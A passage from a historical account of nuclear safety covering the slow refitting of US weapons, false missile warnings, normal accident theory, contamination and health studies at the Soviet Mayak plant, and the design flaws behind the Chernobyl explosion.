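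### Sixteen years of warnings

The fixes reached the weapons slowly. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about thirty years, wrote a history of the subject that the National Security Archive obtained. He writes that in 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that seven types of aircraft-carried weapon needed refitting or retirement. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions." Sandia's staff toured with a display of weapon parts they had burned and crushed, and some defense officials took this as an attack on their management.

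A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict how severe an accident would set off some of the weapons. Sandia's experts singled out four of them as urgent: the B28 and B53 bombs and two air-defense missiles, Nike-Hercules and Genie. Senior officials decided that more studies were enough, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. The Los Alamos safety committee had reasoned the same way about the tank that killed Cecil Kelley. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. A presidential task group later complained that the technical means to modify the weapons had existed in 1973, but the work had not begun until 1984.

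Schlosser describes a fire that shows what could have happened during the wait. On September 15, 1980, four days before the Damascus explosion, a B-52 carrying B28 bombs and short-range attack missiles (SRAMs) caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The SRAM's warhead was also on Sandia's list of concerns. The fire burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the bomb bay. The weapons were undamaged, and the fire isn't among the 32 official accidents. The warhead at Damascus was the missile version of the B53, so two serious accidents within one week involved weapons whose safety in a fire or explosion Sandia couldn't guarantee.

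Bombers on alert near runways carried the SRAM until June 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew it after laboratory directors had testified to the Senate and the *Washington Post* had reported the danger. The government could act faster, as it did with the W-79 nuclear artillery shell, which it modified within about two years after a fault turned up in early 1988 (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

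### The Drell panel

In 1990 three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, carried out an independent review of nuclear weapons safety at the request of the armed services committees of Congress. They reported that December in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). They had access to secret data, and Foster had once directed Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design warheads, so they weren't hostile outsiders.

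At the start of 1990, 52 percent of American weapons had the modern electrical protection and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. Most of the stockpile therefore fell short of modern safety criteria, some of which dated from 1968. The panel also found that, for some warheads, an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than experts had estimated. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate an accident in three dimensions, and the results showed that the older two-dimensional calculations were inadequate and sometimes misleading.

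The panel was especially worried about the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the Navy had chosen conventional explosive for it, and the missile's designers placed the warheads in a ring around a third-stage motor whose propellant could detonate. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and set off the warheads' explosive. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's maximum range by less than 4 percent. Cheney maintained that the W88 was safe when properly deployed, and the Navy still uses it.

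Drell and his colleagues put much of the blame on organization. The armed service that wanted a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members of those groups reported to the same service. In the Department of Energy, the post responsible for warheads had been vacant or held by a temporary official for more than three years. The panel wanted teams whose only job was to look for flaws and who could report directly to both cabinet secretaries. It also thought anyone who proposed a weapon should have to prove it safe, "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe."

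### Why the count says so little

The arithmetic supports the panel's distrust of a clean record. If each accident has the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion in 32 accidents is (1 − *p*)³². That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9 percent, so a 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 9 percent per accident.

Counting all 32 accidents overstates the evidence that the weapons were safe. According to the official summaries, 16 of them involved no complete weapon with its nuclear material in place, so they could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Some of the bombs had no nuclear capsule in them, for example, and one plane carried only capsules. Counting only the other 16 raises the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident to about 17 percent. If that chance had been 5 percent, there would still have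 been a 44 percent chance of no nuclear explosion in any of the 16.

Walske's target was a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident. Confirming that from the accident record alone would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The longer internal lists add little evidence, because most of their entries are events that couldn't have set off a bomb of any design, like the man stumbling beside the truck.

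The engineering evidence is much more useful because it shows how each safeguard behaved. Sandia's examination of the two Goldsboro bombs found a weakness shared by every other bomb of that model, and the burned circuit boards revealed faults in weapons that had never crashed. But the panel thought it physically impossible to confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every contingency. More than twenty years later, Breaking Defense (2013) quoted an official report that gave the same reason, the "infinite combination of possibilities" for what might happen to a weapon.

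### The optimists' case

In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Livermore physicist Ray Kidder told Congress that the weapons' nuclear safety record was "perfect" after 45 years. He was answering questions about whether further safety improvements required more nuclear tests. That record of no accidental nuclear explosions has now lasted more than eighty years, and it covers every nuclear-armed state, since such an explosion would be very hard to hide.

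The count of detonations is weak evidence, but the optimists have better arguments, including the fall in accidents. The official list has 31 accidents between 1950 and the middle of 1968, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate there would have been about 20 more by the end of 1980, but there was one. The end of airborne alert must account for much of the drop, since most of the earlier accidents involved bombers and the transport planes that carried their weapons.

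The other argument is that the most worrying designs are gone. The B28, the B53 and the SRAM have all left the arsenal, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, argued that American weapons were technically safe and getting safer as older types were retired. He was opposing the laboratories' case for money to redesign warheads.

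These are good reasons to think an accidental detonation is much less likely today than in 1961. They have less bearing on the earlier period, when officials judged the risk close to zero while Sandia's own engineers were finding that it was higher.

### False warnings

Strong links keep a stray current from setting off a bomb, but they can't keep a leader from ordering a launch because of a false report of an attack.

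On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the computers that handled live warnings. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

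On June 3, 1980, displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later. Technicians traced it to a 46-cent computer chip, which was putting stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

The best-known Soviet case remained secret until the 1990s. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command post near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He wasn't certain, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Soviet investigators later concluded that the system had registered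 sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

In the two American cases, people followed procedure by checking a suspicious display against separate sensors, and within minutes the checks showed that the warnings were false. Petrov had no such confirmation when he reported a false alarm, and an officer who trusted the computer could have passed the warning up the chain of command. No one knows how Soviet leaders would have responded.

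Custody of the weapons can also fail when nobody is under pressure. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 without checking whether the warheads were dummies. The plane flew them to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours, during which the missiles had no special guard. Several people had to skip a check for that to happen. Discipline had weakened since the Cold War, but warhead design had improved, and the strong links and insensitive explosive in these warheads kept the danger of an explosion slight.

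### Two theories and a test

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island accident, set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its managers are, because nobody can foresee every combination of small failures. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. It is tightly coupled when one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact. Perrow thought this risk made some technologies, including nuclear weapons, too dangerous to keep.

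High-reliability theory predicts the opposite for the best-run organizations. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it ought to favor high-reliability theory: the military had plenty of money, strict discipline, isolation from the public and no record of an accidental nuclear detonation. If normal accident theory could explain events even there, that would be strong evidence for it.

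Sagan used declassified records and interviews to look for near misses and what the military had learned from them. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when forces were on their highest alert. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off an alarm meant to warn nearby bases of sabotage. At one base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to ring the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove his car onto the runway to stop them.

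During the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida because they were running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, test data was again mistaken for an attack. Sagan saw such repeated errors as evidence that the military learned poorly, partly because it had reasons to treat near misses as successes and to blame individuals for them.

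The Thule crash was his best example of a safeguard that created a new danger. The B-52 was there to watch an early-warning radar station. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. But if the bomber's crash had destroyed the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked like the start of a war. The planners had apparently not considered that possibility.

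Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better, and that luck accounted for some of the safety. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the high-reliability studies, replied in a 1994 journal symposium that Sagan had tested a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had described what certain organizations did and how demanding it was, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. They doubted that the two approaches were rivals. They also objected that Perrow's theory is very hard to refute, because any accident confirms it, while decades without one only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet.

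That objection has force, because Sagan had no detonations to explain and had to study near misses instead. A near miss fits both theories, since something failed and something else prevented a disaster. How each one ended is more informative. At Goldsboro a safety switch prevented a detonation as designed, and in 1979 and 1980 officers followed a procedure designed for that situation. These cases support the high-reliability side. At Grand Forks the wind saved the bombs, and in Wisconsin an officer had to improvise with a car, which supports Sagan's view that some of the safety was luck. Neither school has said how many cases of each kind it would expect, and the files from the other nuclear-armed states, which might show whether the American mix was typical, are mostly still closed.

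## Dose measurements and health studies: the Mayak plutonium plant

Russia has opened enough records from Mayak, a Soviet weapons plant near Kyshtym in the southern Urals, for outsiders to estimate the harm it did. Mayak made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Its waste exposed tens of thousands of villagers to radiation, and the government concealed the exposure for about forty years. During that time, state doctors and technicians examined some of the villagers and measured the radioactivity in their food and bones. The health studies that grew out of this work are now among the longest of their kind.

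### A plant in a hurry

Stalin's government wanted to catch up with the United States as fast as possible. Mayak's first reactor started in 1948, and the plant that separated the plutonium started early in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, about five years earlier than the Americans expected.

Kosenko's *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010) draws on her career as a doctor to the exposed villagers and on the memoirs of plant staff. Uranium fuel is most radioactive just after it leaves a reactor, so a plant normally lets it cool for months before dissolving it. Mayak's managers shortened this wait, which raised the dose to everyone who handled the fuel.

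The designers had no tested way to treat the liquid waste and no time to develop one, so they chose a temporary arrangement. The most radioactive waste would go into steel tanks. Less radioactive waste, up to 10 curies a day, would go into the Techa, a small river that flowed out of the plant's grounds. In 1950 the government demanded much more plutonium, the tanks filled up, and the plant poured far more waste into the river than planned.

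### The Techa River

The outfall had no flow meters, which managers attributed to the need for secrecy, so scientists have had to reconstruct the total discharge. The usual estimate is 76 million cubic meters of liquid containing about 2.75 million curies. According to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women from the riverside villages, 95 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. That averages about 4,000 curies a day, 400 times the planned limit.

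Plant officials later told Kosenko they had done this because they hoped the river would dilute the waste. But the Techa carries only about a thousandth as much water as the Columbia, which took the cooling water from Hanford's reactors.

Thirty-nine villages stood along the Techa. On the upper river, only 9 percent of the people got their water from wells, and the rest used the river for drinking, bathing, and watering their gardens and cattle. Technicians first tested the water in July 1951, more than two years after the discharges began. In 1952 they recorded 5.4 roentgens an hour on the shore of a pond at Metlino, seven kilometers downstream. A roentgen of gamma radiation gives a dose of about one rem, so a woman washing clothes there would have received about the current annual limit for a nuclear worker in one hour.

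Kosenko puts the population of the riverside villages at 27,000. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues count more than 30,000 exposed people in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (2023), because they include everyone who lived in the villages at some time between 1950 and 1961. About 100,000 more people lived farther down the river system, where doses were lower.

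The authorities began moving villagers in 1953 and eventually moved several thousand from about 20 villages. In 1957 the head of the plant's outdoor monitoring recommended leaving Muslyumovo and the larger villages downstream of it in place, which would save at least 70 million rubles. The ministry agreed. Most people in Muslyumovo did not receive the money to leave until 2010.

### The lake and the tank

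In 1951 a government committee told the plant to reduce its discharges into the Techa River, and managers instead began sending waste to Lake Karachay, a shallow bog on the plant's grounds with no outlet. Kosenko puts the radioactivity that accumulated there at 120 million curies, more than forty times what went into the Techa.

From 1953 the most radioactive waste went into new steel tanks, each in a concrete cell and surrounded by water that carried away the decay heat. Some of the instruments that measured temperature and liquid level soon failed. In 1957 the cooling of tank 14 also failed. The water in the waste boiled away and left 70 to 80 tons of dry nitrate and acetate salts. Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so the mixture exploded when it reached about 350°C.

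On the afternoon of September 29, a technician noticed yellow smoke and thought there was an electrical fault. Four men in gas masks felt their way along a corridor below, found nothing wrong with the wiring, noticed it was very hot and came back up. Soon afterward the tank exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw off its 160-ton concrete lid, though the blast itself killed nobody.

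This accident, usually called the Kyshtym disaster, released 20 million curies. About nine-tenths fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the other 2 million northeast. Estimates of the contaminated area differ because they use different thresholds. Strontium-90 was at least twice the level already there from bomb tests across 23,000 square kilometers, where 270,000 people lived. The official Soviet limit for permanent residence was twenty times that threshold, and contamination exceeded it across about 1,000 square kilometers, where about 10,000 people lived.

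Soldiers moved the 1,100 people nearest the plant within two weeks. They had already received an average of about 520 millisieverts, more than two centuries of natural background radiation. Moving them so soon cut their dose by a factor of 15. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people in all, but most waited between eight months and almost two years. By then the short-lived isotopes had decayed, and moving reduced their doses by only 6 to 24 percent.

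In 1967 a drought exposed part of Karachay's bed, and the wind blew radioactive dust off it. Russian scientists usually estimate that the dust carried about 600 curies and reached some 40,000 people. Another widely repeated estimate is 5 million curies and half a million people. That is hard to believe, because 5 million curies would be more than twice what the 1957 explosion spread beyond the plant, and that explosion led to mass evacuations.

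### What the villagers heard

From December 1952 the authorities repeatedly banned the use of river water, but the orders were secret, so most villagers never learned of them. Officials who passed on a warning blamed the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock, or "acid-base releases." People kept drinking the water. The plant's superiors then asked the health ministry to add something harmless to the river to make it repellent, and the ministry refused. When families had to leave, officials told them the collective farms were expanding and made them sign a promise not to discuss where they had lived or why they had moved.

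After the explosion in 1957, people again left without an explanation. A man from Berdyanish, one of the nearest villages, recalled soldiers shooting livestock in front of their owners and a rumor that the people would be shot next. Farther out, the authorities demolished the village of Russkaya Karabolka but left its neighbor, Tatarskaya Karabolka, in place, with guarded land 200 to 300 meters from the houses. Schoolchildren from Tatarskaya Karabolka helped tear down the contaminated buildings, and in 2003 a court recognized them as cleanup workers.

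Doctors could not tell their patients that radiation had made them ill. In the worst years, medical orderlies who didn't know about the radiation diagnosed brucellosis, anemia or alcoholism, and wrote the same causes on death certificates. Specialists who did know arrived later and diagnosed 1,159 cases of chronic radiation sickness, a condition that Soviet doctors had defined. In Metlino, they diagnosed it in 60 percent of the people they examined. Its symptoms are fatigue, bone pain and low blood counts, but brucellosis was common in the area and causes similar symptoms, and nobody had examined these people before the exposure. A review of the 1959 examinations called such a high rate dubious, and a committee accepted that some of the diagnoses lacked sufficient grounds. Secrecy therefore also affected the medical evidence, as doctors almost certainly missed real cases in the early years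 and may have diagnosed too many afterward.

### Reconstructing the doses

To find out whether radiation caused cancer, epidemiologists need to know who was exposed and how much radiation each person received. The Soviet state had kept no list of exposed people. In the 1980s a research center in Chelyabinsk compiled one, largely from old household tax registers, though some registers had disappeared along with the villages.

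Researchers can estimate a dose decades later from strontium-90, because the body stores it in bone as it does calcium and its half-life is about 29 years. In 1974 the center began measuring strontium in living people with a whole-body counter, which detects radiation coming out of the body. Researchers use these measurements and a model of how quickly bone loses strontium to estimate how much a person swallowed around 1950. They then estimate the intake of other isotopes from their proportions in the river water. Finally, they add the external dose, which they estimate from radiation measured on the riverbanks and streets and the time people probably spent there.

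Dose estimates for individuals are rough. For people in the path of the 1957 plume, researchers put the uncertainty in an individual dose at a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If the best estimate is 30 milligray, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true dose is between 11 and 80. Independent errors matter less in a large group, because some estimates are too high and others too low. But an error in the assumed contamination of the river would make thousands of estimates wrong in the same direction, and adding more people to the study wouldn't correct this. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* shows how to widen the margins of error to allow for shared errors like this.

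### Cancer among the villagers

Leukemia was the clearest effect in the Techa villages. Strontium in bone irradiates the marrow, where leukemia starts, and the disease is rare enough for a modest number of extra cases to stand out. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* summarizes early analyses that attributed about 20 of 50 leukemia deaths to the radiation. Most of the extra cases came 5 to 20 years after the contamination began. The estimated excess was 0.85 cases a year for every 10,000 people who received one gray, with a range from 0.2 to 1.5. In follow-up through 2007, leukemia again rose with dose.

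Radiation raised the rate of solid cancers (tumors in organs such as the stomach and lungs) by a much smaller percentage. In a follow-up of the Techa villagers through 2007, Russian and American epidemiologists attributed roughly 2 percent of solid cancer deaths, or about 50, to radiation.

Researchers also studied a separate group of 21,427 people from the path of the 1957 plume. Their average dose to the stomach was 28 milligray, about as much as natural background radiation gives in twelve years. Solid cancers had killed 1,039 of them by 2006, and researchers attributed 26 of these deaths to radiation. They estimated that 100 milligray raises the risk of dying of a solid cancer by 7 percent, with an uncertainty range from under 1 percent to 14 percent. The increase in risk with dose depends entirely on the people with the highest doses, and an earlier analysis, with 30 years of data, found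 no significant link between dose and cancer.

Together these estimates come to about a hundred cancer deaths, and few people belong to both groups. The doctors who examined the evacuees found lowered blood counts but no case of acute radiation sickness, so the medical record doesn't support the claim in some popular accounts that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness after the explosion.

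A hundred is probably too low, because the studies omit people farther down the rivers and researchers lost track of many who moved away. In the 1957 group, researchers couldn't tell whether 16 percent were alive or dead, and another 19 percent had left the area. The biggest gap is among the cleanup workers. Kosenko estimates that at least 20,000 military construction workers took part, usually without dosimeters of their own, and nobody knows what became of 92 percent of them. The army discharged many as soon as the work was done, and doctors in their hometowns had no reason to suspect radiation.

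### Cancer among the workers

The plant's workers received far higher doses. In one part of the separation plant, soldiers took turns entering an open trench for a few minutes to scoop out radioactive residue, and each could receive about 25 roentgens per turn. A young worker named Alexandr Aliev received 668 roentgens in six months and died within three years of starting the job. A dose like his would have been an emergency at an American weapons site in the same years, though guards and staff there also took risks.

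The pressure to meet production targets also caused accidents. In March 1953 a shift supervisor set off a chain reaction by pouring one container of plutonium solution into another. A vessel held five liters that were not in the records. According to a ministry official quoted by Kosenko, middle managers kept hidden reserves of plutonium to make up losses before their superiors noticed. The supervisor lost both legs but lived another 35 years.

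Researchers set up the worker study in the 1980s and 1990s. It includes everyone who had ever worked in the reactors, the separation plant, the plutonium plant or two support departments, 25,757 people in all, according to *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers*. Because it starts from employment records, it avoids the bias of counting only sick workers. Film badges recorded external doses, which were higher on average than those of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the standard long-term study.

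Plutonium is harder to measure because its radiation can't get out of the body. Workers breathed it in as dust, and some of it stayed in their lungs, liver and bones for decades. Laboratories measured the small amount in their urine and used a model to estimate how much was in the body. Only about 40 percent of the workers at risk have such measurements. *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* examines another problem, which is that illness may change how much plutonium a person excretes.

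By 2008, 895 of the workers had died of lung cancer. Smoking caused many of these deaths, but researchers know the smoking status of most of the workers and can allow for it. Rates of lung, liver and bone cancer all rose with the plutonium dose. In a 2013 analysis, Russian and American epidemiologists estimated that one gray of plutonium radiation to the lungs makes a man about eight times as likely to die of lung cancer at age 60. For women the estimate was about 25 times, with a much wider margin of error.

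The evidence from the plant's workers is stronger than the evidence from the village studies, because the workers' doses were higher and their extra risk was many times larger than the uncertainty. After the first decade, better protection greatly reduced the amount of plutonium that workers inhaled.

Some results are still unpublished. The US Department of Energy had supported the research since 1994 but stopped its funding after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025), in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, say that five projects were unfinished at that point and that a journal was collecting the remaining papers. The studies had by then covered about 30,000 workers and more than 60,000 other residents, some for up to 75 years.

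### Medvedev and his critics

In April 1958, a Copenhagen newspaper reported a Soviet nuclear accident but blamed weapons tests. The story gained wide attention in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in England, mentioned in a *New Scientist* article about dissent among Soviet scientists that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people (Medvedev 1976, *Medvedev Exposes the Kyshtym Explosion*).

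Medvedev had no official documents, so he looked for evidence in Soviet ecology journals, which had published studies of plants and animals in heavily contaminated lakes and forests without naming the location. He worked out from the species that it must be the southern Urals. Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, said he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen road signs telling drivers not to stop, and chimneys standing where villages had been.

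Western nuclear experts disagreed about this evidence. Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers in 1979 and agreed that a large area was contaminated. But experts at Los Alamos thought that minor incidents, rumor and "a history of sloppy practices" were a more likely explanation than a single great explosion, according to a passage quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (Understanding Society, 2019).

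Soran and Stillman (1982) developed that case in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report for the Department of Energy. They proposed that the plant had contaminated the Techa with its cooling water, killed the vegetation with acid fumes and dumped waste in an open pond, which dried out and left the waste to blow away. They were right about the river, and their pond closely resembles Lake Karachay. They also considered a chemical explosion of nitrates, but placed it in the dried mud rather than in a tank. They wrongly treated the plant's routine carelessness as an alternative to the accident, when both had happened. Their laboratory's sponsor was storing its own waste in tanks, and they wrote that Medvedev's claims "bear heavily on" the American debate about nuclear waste.

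### What the CIA knew

The CIA had been collecting reports for years. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper reposted by The Black Vault quotes one from May 1958, relaying what Soviet staff and visitors were saying at the Brussels world's fair. The 1977 newspaper article *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* cites a CIA document of February 1961 about an unusually high number of cancer cases around Chelyabinsk. The public saw these files only in the late 1970s, after Freedom of Information Act requests.

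Historians writing for the Environment & Society Portal say that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs, and that the papers stayed secret to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the CIA's director, makes the first claim doubtful. It called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and referred to a reactor accident instead. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct Medvedev, but the memo advised against it because the agency might "get caught in the middle" of the American argument over nuclear waste.

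The agency knew that something serious had happened but misunderstood what it was, so publishing the proposed account would have misled people. If it had released the raw reports in the 1960s, other scientists could have compared them with the Soviet journals, and American engineers would have had an early warning that dried nitrate waste can explode.

The Soviet government admitted the accident in June 1989, three years after Chernobyl. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, a deputy minister said that a waste tank had exploded, that 2 million curies had escaped and that more than 10,000 people had left the area. The Soviet news agency reported no casualties and said the accident had been kept secret because of the plant's military work. The 2 million curies matched later estimates of what left the site but did not include the other 18 million, which stayed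 there.

### Mayak today

Mayak still operates, as a state enterprise under Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation. It reprocesses used reactor fuel and makes radioactive isotopes.

Workers started filling Lake Karachay with hollow concrete blocks and rock in the late 1970s and covered the last open water in 2015. The lake is now a dry waste store, so its dust can no longer blow away. Contaminated groundwater remains underneath, in a body that Kosenko describes as about 100 meters thick and 10 square kilometers in area. She thinks there is a real danger that it will reach the water supply of large cities.

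Dams on the Techa hold back the most contaminated water in a chain of reservoirs. One of the main dams leaked for years, and engineers finished reinforcing it in 2008. Russian prosecutors charged Mayak's director in 2005 with letting tens of millions of cubic meters of contaminated water into the river between 2001 and 2004, but the case ended in an amnesty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. An international group of scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought Mayak was the most likely source, but Rosatom denied it.

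### Haste or ownership?

Haste explains the contamination of the Techa fairly well. Nearly all the waste went in during the race to build the first bombs, and most of the dumping stopped within months of the first measurements. But Lake Karachay, inside the plant's boundary, had been available as an alternative from the start.

The rush to build a bomb under Stalin doesn't explain what came later. By September 1957, eight years after the Soviet Union got the bomb and four years after Stalin's death, the plant still hadn't replaced the failed instruments on its waste tanks. The decision to leave people in Muslyumovo was about money. The releases of the 2000s happened under a different political system, although the state still owned the plant.

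State ownership can't be the whole explanation either. The American government also owned Hanford and built it in a rush, but Hanford's workers received much lower doses on average than Mayak's. Part of the difference in harm to the public was luck, since Hanford stood beside a huge river. There is too little experience with private plants to settle the question. Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, separated plutonium from used reactor fuel at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972, and later left most of the cleanup to the federal and state governments. But the plant is hard to compare with Mayak or Hanford, because it ran for only six years, under a federal license and long after the wartime rush.

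The Soviet state also had powers that no company has. It could classify the evidence, dictate what doctors told their patients and order villagers to move without giving a reason. It denied collective farmers the internal passports they needed to settle in a city, so people along the Techa River who suspected the water was unsafe had almost no legal way to leave.

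## Inquiries under secrecy: the Chernobyl accident

Secrecy at Mayak mostly hid harm the plant had already done, but at Chernobyl, a power station about 100 kilometers north of Kyiv, it may also have helped cause an accident. Reactor 4 exploded there on April 26, 1986, because of two design flaws that the designers knew about and the operators did not fully understand.

The fullest technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts, wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It reprints the 1991 findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. He had worked at Chernobyl and became its chief engineer after the accident, so he had some reason to blame the reactor's designers, but his commission relied heavily on the designers' own reports and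 letters.

### Two flaws

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type whose fuel sat in vertical tubes of water inside a large stack of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to cause fission. The water removed heat but also absorbed some neutrons. When water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the chain reaction strengthened, the power increased and more water boiled. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the chain reaction.

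At normal power, other effects outweighed this one. The designers also believed that the reactor would shut itself down if all the water turned to steam. Later calculations showed that *k* would instead have risen by about five times the amount needed to make a reactor prompt critical.

The second flaw was in the control rods. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core briefly rose. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

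Both flaws were worse when few rods were in the core. Operators tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin," roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in place. Below 26 they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown worked well from the start at a margin of 30. At 15 it had little effect for the first six seconds, and at 7 it strengthened the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

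### The night of the test

The crew wanted to find out whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a test the year before had failed because the turbine's output fell too fast. Engineers should have settled this before the reactor entered service in December 1983.

Operators began lowering the power early on April 25. At 2 p.m. the Kyiv grid controller asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until 11:10 p.m. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, builds up for hours after a reactor's power drops.

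At 12:28 a.m., while an operator was switching between automatic control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30 or less, for reasons that investigators never established. The test plan called for at least 700. The crew pulled out more rods to overcome the xenon but could steady the reactor at only 200 megawatts, about 6 percent of full power. They decided to go ahead with the test anyway.

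They then started the last two of the eight main pumps. The water entering the core was now close to its boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. The margin was down to eight rods. The crew almost certainly didn't know this, because the computer that calculated it stood 50 meters from the control desk and took minutes to produce a result. Engineers at another plant calculated the figure from a magnetic tape after the accident.

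At 1:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine. Four pumps slowed and water flow fell by 10 to 15 percent, but Shteynberg's commission found no sign that power rose. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nobody has established why. Three seconds later the alarms for excessive power went off. Six seconds after that, instruments showed that a fuel tube had burst. The steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which broke the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down.

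The commission concluded that the rods had set off a surge at the bottom of the core, which then spread as the water boiled. The reactor's design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and suspected that something else, such as a pump failure, had contributed. The IAEA's advisers thought the question hardly mattered, because several faults could have started the same accident.

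### Who knew

On November 30, 1975, a fuel tube burst in the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons appointed a commission, which in 1976 recommended a faster shutdown system and more research into the effect of steam. Its members evidently suspected the design. Nobody installed a faster system until after Chernobyl. Charles Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II* that the details of the Leningrad accident remain classified.

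The KGB was also worried about reactor safety. Samoylov (1983), one of its officers in Moscow, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous because it was practically impossible to fit their reactors with a protective shell.

Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and they also found it in the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the RBMK's physics, warned the designers that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might increase the reaction.

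On February 2, 1984, the design institute wrote to the plants. In the letter, translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, the institute called the effect "a known phenomenon" and said that the power had never risen when all the rods dropped together. It proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. Shteynberg's commission later found that this limit would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, so the designers had not grasped the danger either.

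### Why the operators didn't know

Because of secrecy, the managers of other RBMK plants received a false or at least incomplete explanation of the Leningrad accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the 15-rod limit entered the rules after that accident. Operators thought the limit was meant to keep the power even across the core. They did not know the most important reason for it, which was that the emergency shutdown might not work.

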